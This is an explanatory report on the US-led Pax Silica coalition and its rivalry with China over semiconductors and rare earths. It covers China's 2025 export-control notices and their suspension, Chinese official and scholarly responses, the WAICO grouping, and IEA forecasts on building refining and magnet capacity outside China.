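# Pax Silica and China: the rivalry over semiconductors and rare earths

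## China's 2025 export controls and the founding of Pax Silica

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in magnets, lasers, coatings and electronics. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over nine-tenths of it, according to Global Rift's news brief *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April and October 2025, the Chinese government restricted exports of these metals. In December 2025, the United States and six partners founded Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind artificial intelligence (AI), from minerals to chips. The United States and China have since kept up a trade truce, under which China has suspended the October restrictions but not the April ones.

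### Why rare earths give China leverage

Permanent magnets, which need no electric current, are the most important product in this dispute. The strongest are alloys of neodymium, iron and boron. They weaken when hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium, which belong to the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Electric cars, wind turbines and missiles depend on these magnets. Chipmakers need rare earths for sputtering targets, which are plates of metal or alloy. In a vacuum chamber, ions knock atoms off the plate's surface, and the atoms settle on a silicon wafer as a thin film.

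A motor or a chip contains very little rare earth, and the metal usually accounts for a tiny part of the price. This is much of the reason control over the supply is so useful. A government that withholds a few dollars' worth of dysprosium loses only that much in exports, but it may prevent a factory from finishing a car.

Despite their name, rare earths are not especially scarce in the ground. They occur mixed together and are chemically similar, so the difficult step is separating mined concentrate into individual elements. China does most of the world's separation, which gives it a chokepoint, a step with so few suppliers that one country can block it.

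### The April 2025 licences

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. Two days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its customs administration issued Notice 18, which required export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. The law firm Pillsbury, in *China Suspends Export Controls*, lists them as samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers metals, alloys, oxides, compounds and mixtures, as well as sputtering targets and permanent magnet materials that contain some of these elements.

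Notice 18 adds the goods to China's list of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters can still ship the goods but must first get a permit. MOFCOM decides case by case, though it has since set out some exemptions in published answers to exporters' questions. This lets officials restrict trade to varying degrees without imposing an embargo, since they can approve one buyer quickly and keep another waiting. The requirement applies to all destinations, so exports to a German or Japanese carmaker need the same permit as exports to an American one, although it was the United States that imposed the tariffs preceding the notice.

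China has never suspended these licences. Global Rift reported them still in force on 1 December 2026.

### The October 2025 notices

On 9 October 2025 China greatly expanded its export controls with six notices, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) identifies as numbers 55, 56, 57, 58, 61 and 62. Parts of the package concerned industrial diamonds and other superhard materials, lithium batteries and the graphite used in battery anodes. The rest concerned rare earths. China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled list, bringing the total to 12 of the 17 rare earths, and also restricted exports of some processing equipment.

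Notice 62 required permits for the export of technologies related to rare earths, which affected countries trying to build their own industry. The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* gives the example of MP Materials, a leading American producer, which had support from the Chinese state-owned company Shenghe Resources when it developed its Mountain Pass mine in 2017. The minerals analyst Gracelin Baskaran told the paper that China meant to stop its monopoly technology from leaking abroad. If so, Notice 62 protected the leverage that China used in the other notices.

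Notice 61 was the most unusual of the six because it applied to goods made outside China. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (Jones Day, 2025) calls the notice the ministry's first detailed interpretation of its extraterritorial powers. The United States has long applied the same type of rule to semiconductors.

According to the English translation of China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company outside mainland China would need a Chinese permit to export certain goods to any other place outside China. The goods were samarium-cobalt magnets, neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium, components containing any of these magnets, and certain sputtering targets. Foreign-made versions of these goods fell under the rule if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

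The calculation divides the value of the Chinese rare earths in the product by the value of the whole product, regardless of weight. Suppose, with invented prices, that a Japanese company makes a $5 magnet containing 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The share is 4 per cent, so the company needs Beijing's permission to sell the magnet to a customer in Germany. If the company first builds the magnet into a $150 motor, the share drops to about 0.13 per cent, but the company still needs a permit. In a $300 motor, the share would be about 0.07 per cent, which is below the threshold. The neodymium in the magnet is not counted, even though there is far more of it than dysprosium, because MOFCOM left it off the list of metals used in the calculation.

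Two other clauses had no value threshold. One covered listed goods of Chinese origin that a foreign company re-exported. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) interprets the other as covering listed goods made in foreign factories with Chinese technology. So the maker of the $300 motor might still need a permit if its supplier used Chinese technology to make the magnets.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users, for companies on its control lists and their majority-owned subsidiaries, and for any use that might improve military capabilities. It would decide case by case on goods for making advanced chips, which it defined as logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with 256 or more layers, for the equipment and materials that produce such chips, and for research on AI with potential military uses. The list includes materials that chip factories need,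 though not chips themselves, so the case-by-case clause would have given Chinese officials a say over supplies to the most advanced factories in South Korea, Japan or the United States. It would also have covered Taiwan, because the Chinese term translated as "foreign" means anywhere outside the mainland's borders.

A ministry spokesperson quoted in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025) said that day that the controls were limited in scope and promised measures to make licensing easier. The list of goods was fairly short, but the paperwork was more burdensome, because each seller in the chain had to declare to the next buyer the percentage of Chinese rare-earth content, and many manufacturers do not know where their suppliers' metals come from.

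### The truce

The rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. MOFCOM had set 1 December 2025 as the start date for the 0.1 per cent test, but China suspended the notice on 7 November, after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea. ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025), an entry in a database of chemicals law, records the suspension. Only the clause on re-exported Chinese goods had taken effect, and it was in force for about four weeks.

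The suspension covered all six October notices and ran for a year, to 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September 2026, but their governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal as the suspension neared its end. On 9 November, China extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the extension as part of a wider suspension of Chinese tariffs and trade countermeasures. The ministry did not explain in its statement why it chose two months. The January date was still in place at the start of December.

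A separate dispute concerns gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms makers use. They are critical minerals (raw materials that a government judges essential and at risk of supply failure) but not rare earths. In a 2024 notice, China generally prohibited the export of these minerals and superhard materials to the United States, and promised stricter checks on graphite. It suspended this part of the notice in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, MOFCOM extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told the newspaper that the extension could be seen as a sign of goodwill. The notice's ban on exporting any dual-use item to American military users remains in force.

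Buyers are thus better off than they were in October 2025, but worse off than at the start of that year. They still need licences for the seven elements on the April list, including two that heat-resistant magnets require. China has suspended the October notices but not repealed them, and they will take effect again if it lets the suspension expire, so manufacturers cannot easily treat them as gone.

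### What the Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to

On 12 December 2025, five weeks after China suspended the October notices, representatives of seven governments signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington. The text is little more than a page long and does not mention China or rare earths by name. The signatories write that true economic security "requires reducing excessive dependencies" and finding reliable partners "committed to fair market practices". They object to "non-market practices", overcapacity and "unfair dumping practices", meaning sales abroad at artificially low prices. Western governments routinely use these phrases about Chinese industrial policy, and most readers have understood them to mean China here. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) states that the initiative "is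 designed to help allies reduce their dependence on China".

Pax Silica's scope is very wide. Its signatories encourage partnerships in energy, mineral refining and processing, transport, advanced manufacturing, semiconductors, networks, data centres and "frontier foundation models", the large AI systems on which other software runs. This breadth reflects the founders' view that a shortage at the bottom of the supply chain would slow down everything above it, but it also means that the coalition has no single task by which to judge it.

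The Declaration does not oblige its signatories to do anything. Its verbs are "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "intend", and against unfair trade the signatories promise only "complementary actions as appropriate". It sets no budget or deadline, lists no restricted goods and has no procedure for disputes. The European Commission has confirmed that the text is not legally binding, as Tao (2026) notes in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

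Smaller groups of members are supposed to do the practical work through joint projects. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes several: a programme to modernise ports and customs, starting in Panama; an industrial zone in the Philippines; a training scheme with Stanford University; and a proposed fund with investors from Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Bean supports the coalition but found few tangible results by mid-2026. The governments had not yet announced clear partnerships with the private companies that were meant to do most of the building.

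### Who belongs to it

The seven founding signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring.

The largest expansion came with the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department hosted in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The European Commission announced that it had signed the Declaration on behalf of the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The State Department named ten new countries that week, including Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Italy signed at the end of July. Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories of the Declaration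 by August, while Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the coalition as a whole. The tallies seem to differ partly because it is unclear whether to count the EU alongside its own member states, and whether to count participants that have not signed.

That second uncertainty affects two places that are very important to the chip industry. Taiwan, home of the leading contract chipmaker, TSMC, has taken part since the first summit but is not a signatory. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. Ang (2025) reported at the time, in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, that the Netherlands had joined the first talks without signing. In June 2026 the Dutch government was among those that announced their participation at the summit, according to Tao, who cites the *Financial Times*. An announcement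 of participation is weaker evidence than a published signature, so it is safest to call the Netherlands a participant whose signature on the Declaration remains unconfirmed.

The larger figure of 35, often cited in connection with the June summit, is the number of supporters of a separate document, the AI Opportunity statement. In it, governments commit to pro-growth policies on AI over strict regulation. A country can support that statement without having signed the Declaration.

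The first ten members of Pax Silica, the seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. They agreed to share responsibility for protecting AI supply chains and to set up five working groups. The most detailed account is a Chinese one, 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. It reports that the signatories define "sensitive technologies" to include raw materials, the means of production, software and know-how, and "critical infrastructure" to include ports, energy systems and digital platforms. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. The ten now have more precise definitions than in 2025, but still no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint rules on exports to China.

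### Washington's case for the coalition

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, is the initiative's main author. He gave his fullest defence of it on 29 January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Pax Silica* (2026). He said that supply chains have become tools of political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash".

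Helberg's argument starts from the damage that Chinese controls did outside the United States, where he said they had provoked a crisis in "the global economy". The wording of the Chinese notices supports him. The gallium ban targeted only the United States, but the April licences apply to buyers in every country, and the October rule would have required a Japanese company to ask Beijing before selling a magnet to a German one. Allies that had no part in Trump's tariffs faced the same permits as the Americans. At India's signing in February, Helberg put the point as a slogan, which became the headline of Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

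Helberg then argued that companies would not have solved the problem on their own. A chip designer sends its plans to a manufacturer and receives finished chips, often without knowing which mines or refineries supplied the raw materials. Even a company that wanted a second source might not find one because, he said, one country has a long record of flooding the market and "sinking the price of commodities whenever competitors arise". Investors will not build a refinery if they expect prices to collapse as soon as it opens. Governments can encourage them to invest by acting together against dumping and giving one another's producers preferred access to their markets. Helberg said that talks on such access for minerals had begun.

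Helberg explained the choice of a coalition over an American programme by saying that "not every country has every capability". Minerals might come from Africa, be refined in South Korea and end up in products designed in California. Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors and runs some of the world's best ports. Helberg estimated that the participants together had roughly 76 per cent of global chipmaking capacity, a share that probably includes Taiwan's. He called the United States one of the few countries with most of the capabilities it needs, but Bean says no nation can do this alone, "not even the United States". The October notices make Bean's view more convincing, because the United States had chip designers, mines and a great deal of money in 2025 and still had to negotiate for a suspension.

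The claim that the coalition is not meant to isolate anyone is harder to assess. Helberg said in a speech, "It's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy," and described the aim as reliable supplies at a competitive price. But in the same speech he talked about "our opponents" and winning a race. When a reporter suggested that he was avoiding the subject of China, he replied that at least half of the conversation had been about it.

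Helberg's remarks on membership are better evidence, and they imply that members may go on trading with China if they keep certain technologies and infrastructure out of its hands. He rejected a "purity test" for countries that had done business with China because "you would quickly run out of friends". A Japanese journalist asked whether good relations with Beijing ruled out mineral-rich countries such as Vietnam, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Helberg said they probably did not, because minerals are much less sensitive than chipmaking. Kazakhstan signed the Declaration five months later. But he also expected partners to accept "pretty strict standards", and he gave the example of a member whose biggest port turns out to belong to a foreign military.

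## How China has responded to Pax Silica

Chinese officials have seldom mentioned Pax Silica by name. The detailed criticism comes from state newspapers and scholars at state research institutes, who go well beyond what government spokespeople have said. Their articles indicate how people close to the government see the coalition, but do not commit Beijing to anything.

### What officials have said

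We found no comment from China's foreign or commerce ministry on the launch of Pax Silica in December 2025. Two Chinese complaints from early 2026 were about separate American plans for trade in minerals, though they could be mistaken for responses to Pax Silica.

On 4 February the State Department hosted a ministerial meeting on critical minerals, and the US trade representative announced plans with the European Commission and Japan for measures such as price floors, which guarantee producers a minimum price. Asked the next day about a new minerals alliance chaired by South Korea, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China opposed "exclusive blocs" that disrupt trade, according to Global Times' *China opposes setting 'exclusive blocs' that undermine global trade order* (2026). On 13 March another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, objected to "rules of small groupings" when asked about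 a minerals agreement between the United States, Japan and the EU, according to Global Times' *China calls for keeping global critical mineral supply chains safe, stable* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that China had threatened to retaliate against any bloc that targeted its mineral exports.

In September a reporter asked Guo about an American pilot project in Panama to certify the origin, route and legal compliance of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) discusses the project as part of Pax Silica and puts its cost at $50 million. The reporter mentioned media claims that the project served to contain China. Guo did not repeat them, but replied that closed "small circles" and geopolitical calculation would hold back technological progress in developing countries, including those in Latin America and the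 Caribbean, as Wan (2026) reports in *外交部：地缘政治算计不利于全球南方实现技术发展*.

The closest thing to a direct official response came in November, after ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang Mengran, 2026), the foreign ministry repeated that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive small circles. Officials had said much the same about a minerals agreement and a customs project. They may see all three as a single American policy, or the spokespeople may just have been using stock phrases.

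### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping launched in July 2026. It will be an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela as signatories. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the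 first to ratify the agreement, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

WAICO is only partly a rival to Pax Silica. Its members say they want cooperation and global governance that make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and Guo has promised practical help for developing countries. These aims do not cover mines, ports or chip factories, which are central to Pax Silica. The two groupings compete more directly over whose AI other countries will use. Xi promoted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the American government wants its partners to build on American systems.

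### The August letter and Beijing's answer

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose between Pax Silica and the Chinese body. Some of them had never signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The department called signing the Declaration "a commitment" and ruled out joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". Countries that also joined the Chinese body would lose their place in the coalition.

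Kazakhstan caused the alarm. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July, and in August it was the only country known to belong to both. It also has large reserves of critical minerals, so if Washington expelled it, Pax Silica would lose some of the supplies it wants to secure.

The letter is weaker evidence of American policy than its wording suggests. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the State Department would send it or whether officials might still change it. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The Declaration is also non-binding, and The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* interprets the letter as an attempt to make up for this.

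China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "stifle global AI advances". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian gave a fuller answer on 19 August, when the Chinese news outlet The Paper asked about the letter. He said that every country had the right to choose its partners according to its own conditions and needs, and that China "firmly opposes forcing countries to take sides". He called on governments to give up zero-sum thinking and respect one another's "digital sovereignty". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026), does not mention Pax Silica or Kazakhstan and contains no threat of countermeasures.

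Lin had made the same argument a month earlier, before the letter leaked, when he summarised a position paper that China had just submitted to an international forum on cyber security (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026*, 2026). In it, China argued that countries should choose AI technologies, products and services for themselves and that nobody should force them to take sides. The American draft therefore gave Beijing an example of the pressure it had been warning about. The China analyst Rui Ma, quoted by The Next Web, argued that the letter might do Washington more harm than good, because other countries would see the United States restricting access and China offering open technology.

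### State media

The fullest recent attack in the state press is Zhang Mengran's commentary on the San Francisco Declaration in *Science and Technology Daily*. Zhang argues that a mature AI system may combine North American algorithms, East Asian manufacturing, European ideas about governance and uses from emerging markets. Zhang says governments that try to remove China from this network will raise their companies' costs, slow development and lose customers. The commentary draws heavily on Western sources, including an Associated Press investigation that found American export controls were helping China's own chipmakers to grow.

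Zhang Mengran also cites the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which judged in January that the original Declaration was a political signal and not a new policy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the commentary, which warns of higher costs, because a signal alone cannot raise costs. The warning applies only if members go on to restrict what they buy from China or sell to it, which they have not jointly agreed to do.

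### Three scholars on the "silicon curtain"

In February 2026, after India joined Pax Silica, *Huanqiu*, the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, published *美国试图拉下一道冷战式“硅幕”?难!*, a roundtable by Li, Zhang and Liu, three scholars at state institutes. The title means that Washington will struggle to lower a "silicon curtain", a reference to the Iron Curtain of the Cold War. The scholars disagree about how much of a threat the coalition poses.

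Li Zheng, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, takes Pax Silica the most seriously. He contrasts it with the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy, which used export controls and blacklists to keep a few key technologies from China. Li thinks Pax Silica's organisers want to rearrange the whole supply chain around the United States, including minerals, energy, industrial parks and logistics. Export controls remain the foundation, but Washington would use them as "policy building blocks" and persuade members to write them into their own laws. Li warns that China must avoid being "priced" as well as blocked, meaning that Chinese companies might still be able to sell abroad, but only at a higher cost and under standards set by others.

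Later events support part of Li's analysis. As he described, the definitions in the San Francisco Declaration cover raw materials and ports as well as chips. His prediction about domestic laws has less support so far.

Zhang Weiwei, of the China Institute of International Studies, focuses on what the coalition would do to its own members. She traces it to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which includes a section on American leadership in AI diplomacy, and argues that its purpose is to make the world depend on American technology, products and standards. In her account, Washington chose partners for their industry, markets, money or diplomatic usefulness, and expects them to follow its lead. For poorer countries, she draws on dependency theory from development economics, which holds that a rich "centre" keeps a poor "periphery" from developing by controlling its trade, capital and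 technology.

Zhang Weiwei gives no example of a member that Pax Silica has harmed, though February would have been early to find one. But some Europeans have expressed a similar worry about the parallel minerals talks. Tobias Gehrke, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, said Europe was better off working with the Americans but should have no illusions, because American minerals policy was also "America First". Andreas Kroll, who runs a German rare-earth trading firm, said some of his customers were considering moving production to the United States to secure supplies. Global Times took both remarks from Politico and had an obvious interest in repeating them, but neither man was speaking for China.

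Liu Weidong, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that the technological curtain between the United States and China will fail. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so the Iron Curtain cost them little. The American and Chinese economies are closely linked, and American companies that left China would lose revenue and feedback from a huge market. Liu adds that restrictions have pushed China to develop its own technology faster.

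Liu's comparison with the Cold War explains why a complete separation is unlikely, and he describes the American policy as selective. But a selective policy could still work. Close trade gives each side more to withhold, and a government can only put this kind of pressure on a country that buys something from it. China's rare-earth licences are effective because other countries buy its rare earths.

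### How well the Chinese case holds up

US officials reply that the coalition is not designed to exclude anyone, and Helberg saw little obstacle in Vietnam's, Indonesia's and Kazakhstan's ties with Beijing. By the end of July all three had signed the WAICO agreement. Under the August draft, Vietnam and Indonesia would have to leave the Chinese organisation to join Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, would have to leave one. If the State Department adopted those terms, Helberg's earlier description would be hard to defend.

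Helberg had also been more candid about China in a remark to Politico that Gizmodo quotes. He said partners that coordinated on economic security could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, by denying China the chance to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors.

Membership does not protect a country from American controls either. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, and in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, on the ground that chips might reach China through them. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reports that Guo called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", which means applying one country's law to business in others.

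But China claimed the same kind of jurisdiction in its suspended October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods. That claim is hard to reconcile with Lin's principle that countries may decide for themselves whom to work with. China's customers also already know the dependence that Zhang Weiwei fears from the April 2025 licences.

Beijing defends its controls as national security measures, and when it introduced the April licences it also cited its international obligations, including those on preventing the spread of weapons. Officials have since stressed that they want lawful trade to continue. In December 2025 He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesperson, said the ministry had approved some applications for general licences, which are meant to make compliant exports easier, Global Times reported. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times in November 2026 that the controls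 also help prevent greater international instability, and that clear signals let companies prepare for changes in supply.

China's security argument for its export controls has some merit, since missile makers use rare-earth magnets and China has kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users. But security alone does not explain why the timing of the controls has so closely followed the tariff dispute. American officials have a similar problem when they call chip controls purely defensive and then discuss them in trade talks.

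### What China has done

China has taken several steps that affect Pax Silica members since the coalition's launch, though the available reports do not present them as retaliation for it. In February 2026 the commerce ministry placed 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use their dual-use imports. It also put other Japanese entities on its export control list. Japan is a founding member of Pax Silica, but the ministry cited Japan's "remilitarization" as its reason, according to Global Times.

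On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a Chinese company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

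The idea predates the dispute over the letter. The Next Web notes that Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its leading models. The draft is in tension with the offer Xi made that month. If China adopts it, a Chinese company may need a government licence to install a restricted model on the servers of a fellow WAICO member.

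## Whether members can replace Chinese rare earths

By the mid-2030s, mines outside China could supply most of the rare earths that the rest of the world needs for magnets. The plants that separate the elements and make the magnets are much further behind. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its 32 member governments on energy supply, published a detailed forecast in *Rare Earth Elements*. It focuses on the four elements that matter most for magnets: the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, and the heavy ones dysprosium and terbium.

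### From the mine to the magnet

China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024. Mining is the easiest step to replace because many countries have deposits. MP Materials runs the Mountain Pass mine in California and Lynas Rare Earths runs Mount Weld in Australia. Companies plan further mines in Australia, Brazil, Tanzania and elsewhere.

China's share rises to 91 per cent at the next step, refining, which includes separation. To separate the elements, refiners typically dissolve the concentrate and mix the solution with an organic solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. They repeat this many times because each pass changes the proportions only a little. In a hypothetical case where each pass doubled the ratio of one element to another, ten passes would turn an even mixture into one of about 1,000 to 1. If each pass raised the ratio by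 only a tenth, reaching the same purity would take 73 passes. Separating elements with similar chemistry therefore requires large and expensive plants. The IEA puts the capital cost of refining at about $200,000 per tonne, twice that of mining. Chemicals, energy and the handling of radioactive waste also cost more outside China, where one common process is between 2.5 and 10 times as expensive to run.

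China's share of rare earth refining has begun to fall. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia brought it down to 85 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The agency expects the share to fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if companies finish their planned projects on schedule.

A refinery produces oxide powders, which another plant must turn into metal and then into alloy. Few companies outside China have the expertise to do this, and many companies planning magnet factories do not yet intend to carry out every stage themselves. A country could therefore have a mine, a refinery and a magnet factory and still need to send its oxide abroad to be made into metal.

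Magnet makers grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heat it until they fuse. China made 94 per cent of these "sintered" magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005. Japan made nearly half in 2005 and now makes about 5 per cent, despite its technical skill. Chinese factories benefit from their scale and from having large customers and equipment makers nearby. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a treatment that improves a magnet's performance. According to the IEA's annual outlook, that equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version. Since December 2023, China has also restricted exports of technology and equipment for nearly every step of production.

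Heavy rare earths are the hardest to replace. China and Myanmar together mine about 83 per cent of the world's supply of dysprosium and terbium. Myanmar's largely informal mines account for more than 40 per cent, and for decades the country has sent its material to China for refining. Separating heavy elements takes up to 40 times as many stages as separating light ones.

Lynas became the first producer of separated heavy rare earths outside China only in May 2025, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com. The company refined them in Malaysia from Australian ore. A Japanese state agency's investment of $250 million more than a decade earlier helped it do so, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

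### The forecast for 2035

The IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow 50% by 2035. It assumes that governments carry out their existing and announced policies, which affect sales of electric cars and wind turbines. Demand would be lower if those technologies spread more slowly or if manufacturers adopted motors with fewer magnets, and higher if governments met more ambitious climate targets.

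| Step | China's share of world output, 2024 | 2035 demand outside China met by existing plants and their expansions | The same, if companies also build every announced project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | about 50% | about 90% |
| Refining | 91% | about 25% | up to 70% |
| Magnets | 94% | well below 20% | about a third |

The first two columns of figures are the IEA's. The IEA's press release *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* describes the 2035 shares as covering "existing and announced" capacity, but the full study counts only operating plants and their planned expansions. The last column is a rough calculation from the study's tonnages. It compares demand of about 55,000 tonnes with the output of all existing and announced projects, many of which still lack funding. Even in this favourable case, countries outside China would have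 to import about two-thirds of their magnets or do without them.

Members could narrow the gap by using less and recycling more. Japan reduced its total demand for rare earths by 30 per cent after China restricted exports in 2010. Recycling could lower the need for mining by up to 35 per cent by 2050, but most recyclable material today is scrap from magnet factories, which are mainly in China.

The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it for refining and about a third for magnets. It contrasts this with the $6.5 trillion of annual production that would be at risk if China fully enforced its October 2025 controls. The $6.5 trillion is the full value of cars, aircraft and other goods that contain rare earths, so it is better read as a measure of exposure than as a forecast of losses.

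### Why investors hesitate

Helberg's warning that investors fear a price collapse applies particularly to refineries, which take years to build and more years to repay their loans. Chinese producers have lower costs and could undercut a new plant throughout that time. The IEA also warns that, because the market is so small, even a few new plants could create a glut. Over the past decade, monthly prices were about twice as volatile for rare earths as for natural gas.

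China's export licences add a political risk. The German think tank MERICS argues that the first companies to build plants outside China face considerable disadvantages, because their profits depend heavily on decisions in Beijing. When Chinese officials withhold licences, prices elsewhere rise and a new refinery looks attractive. If they approve more exports before the refinery has paid off its debts, prices fall again.

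In *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published by the American policy group C3 Solutions in October 2026, David Kemp thinks the evidence that China floods markets to destroy its rivals is weak. He attributes its dominance mainly to specialisation, domestic industrial policy and the West's retreat from a polluting industry. China's intent makes little difference to a lender, because a refinery can fail just as easily when its competitors are merely cheaper.

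A price floor moves part of the risk of low prices to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 per kg for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. If the market price were $70 and the company needed $90 to cover its costs and repay its loans, it would lose $20 on every kilogram without the guarantee. With the guarantee, the Pentagon would pay the $40 difference and the company would make $20. On 1,000 tonnes, the Pentagon would pay $40 million. It would pay $10 million if the market price were $100, and nothing if it were $110.

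These market prices and costs are hypothetical, but MP Materials did record $8.1 million of price-protection income in the third quarter of 2026. That would correspond to a gap of $40 per kilogram on about 200 tonnes, or $10 per kilogram on 810 tonnes. The deal also seems to have reassured private investors. CSIS notes that the company later raised $1 billion from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs.

The guarantee costs taxpayers most when Chinese material is cheapest, and it covers only light rare earths. It also gives ordinary manufacturers no reason to buy the American product, although the Pentagon has promised to take all the magnets from the company's planned second factory for ten years.

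A high price today is a poor substitute for a guaranteed one, as the market for yttrium, one of the seven elements on China's April 2025 list, shows. On 17 November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide, which engine makers use in heat-resistant coatings, sold for about $1,650 per kg in North America and about $9 in China. At a hypothetical production cost of $50 per kg, a new refinery would earn about $1,600 per kg at the North American price and lose about $41 at the Chinese price. China's export restrictions account for much of the difference, and Beijing could relax them before the refinery opened.

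The yttrium market is also tiny. China exported 333 tons to the United States in the eight months before the controls, according to CSIS. At November's Chinese price, that would be worth about $3 million, far too little to support a large refinery.

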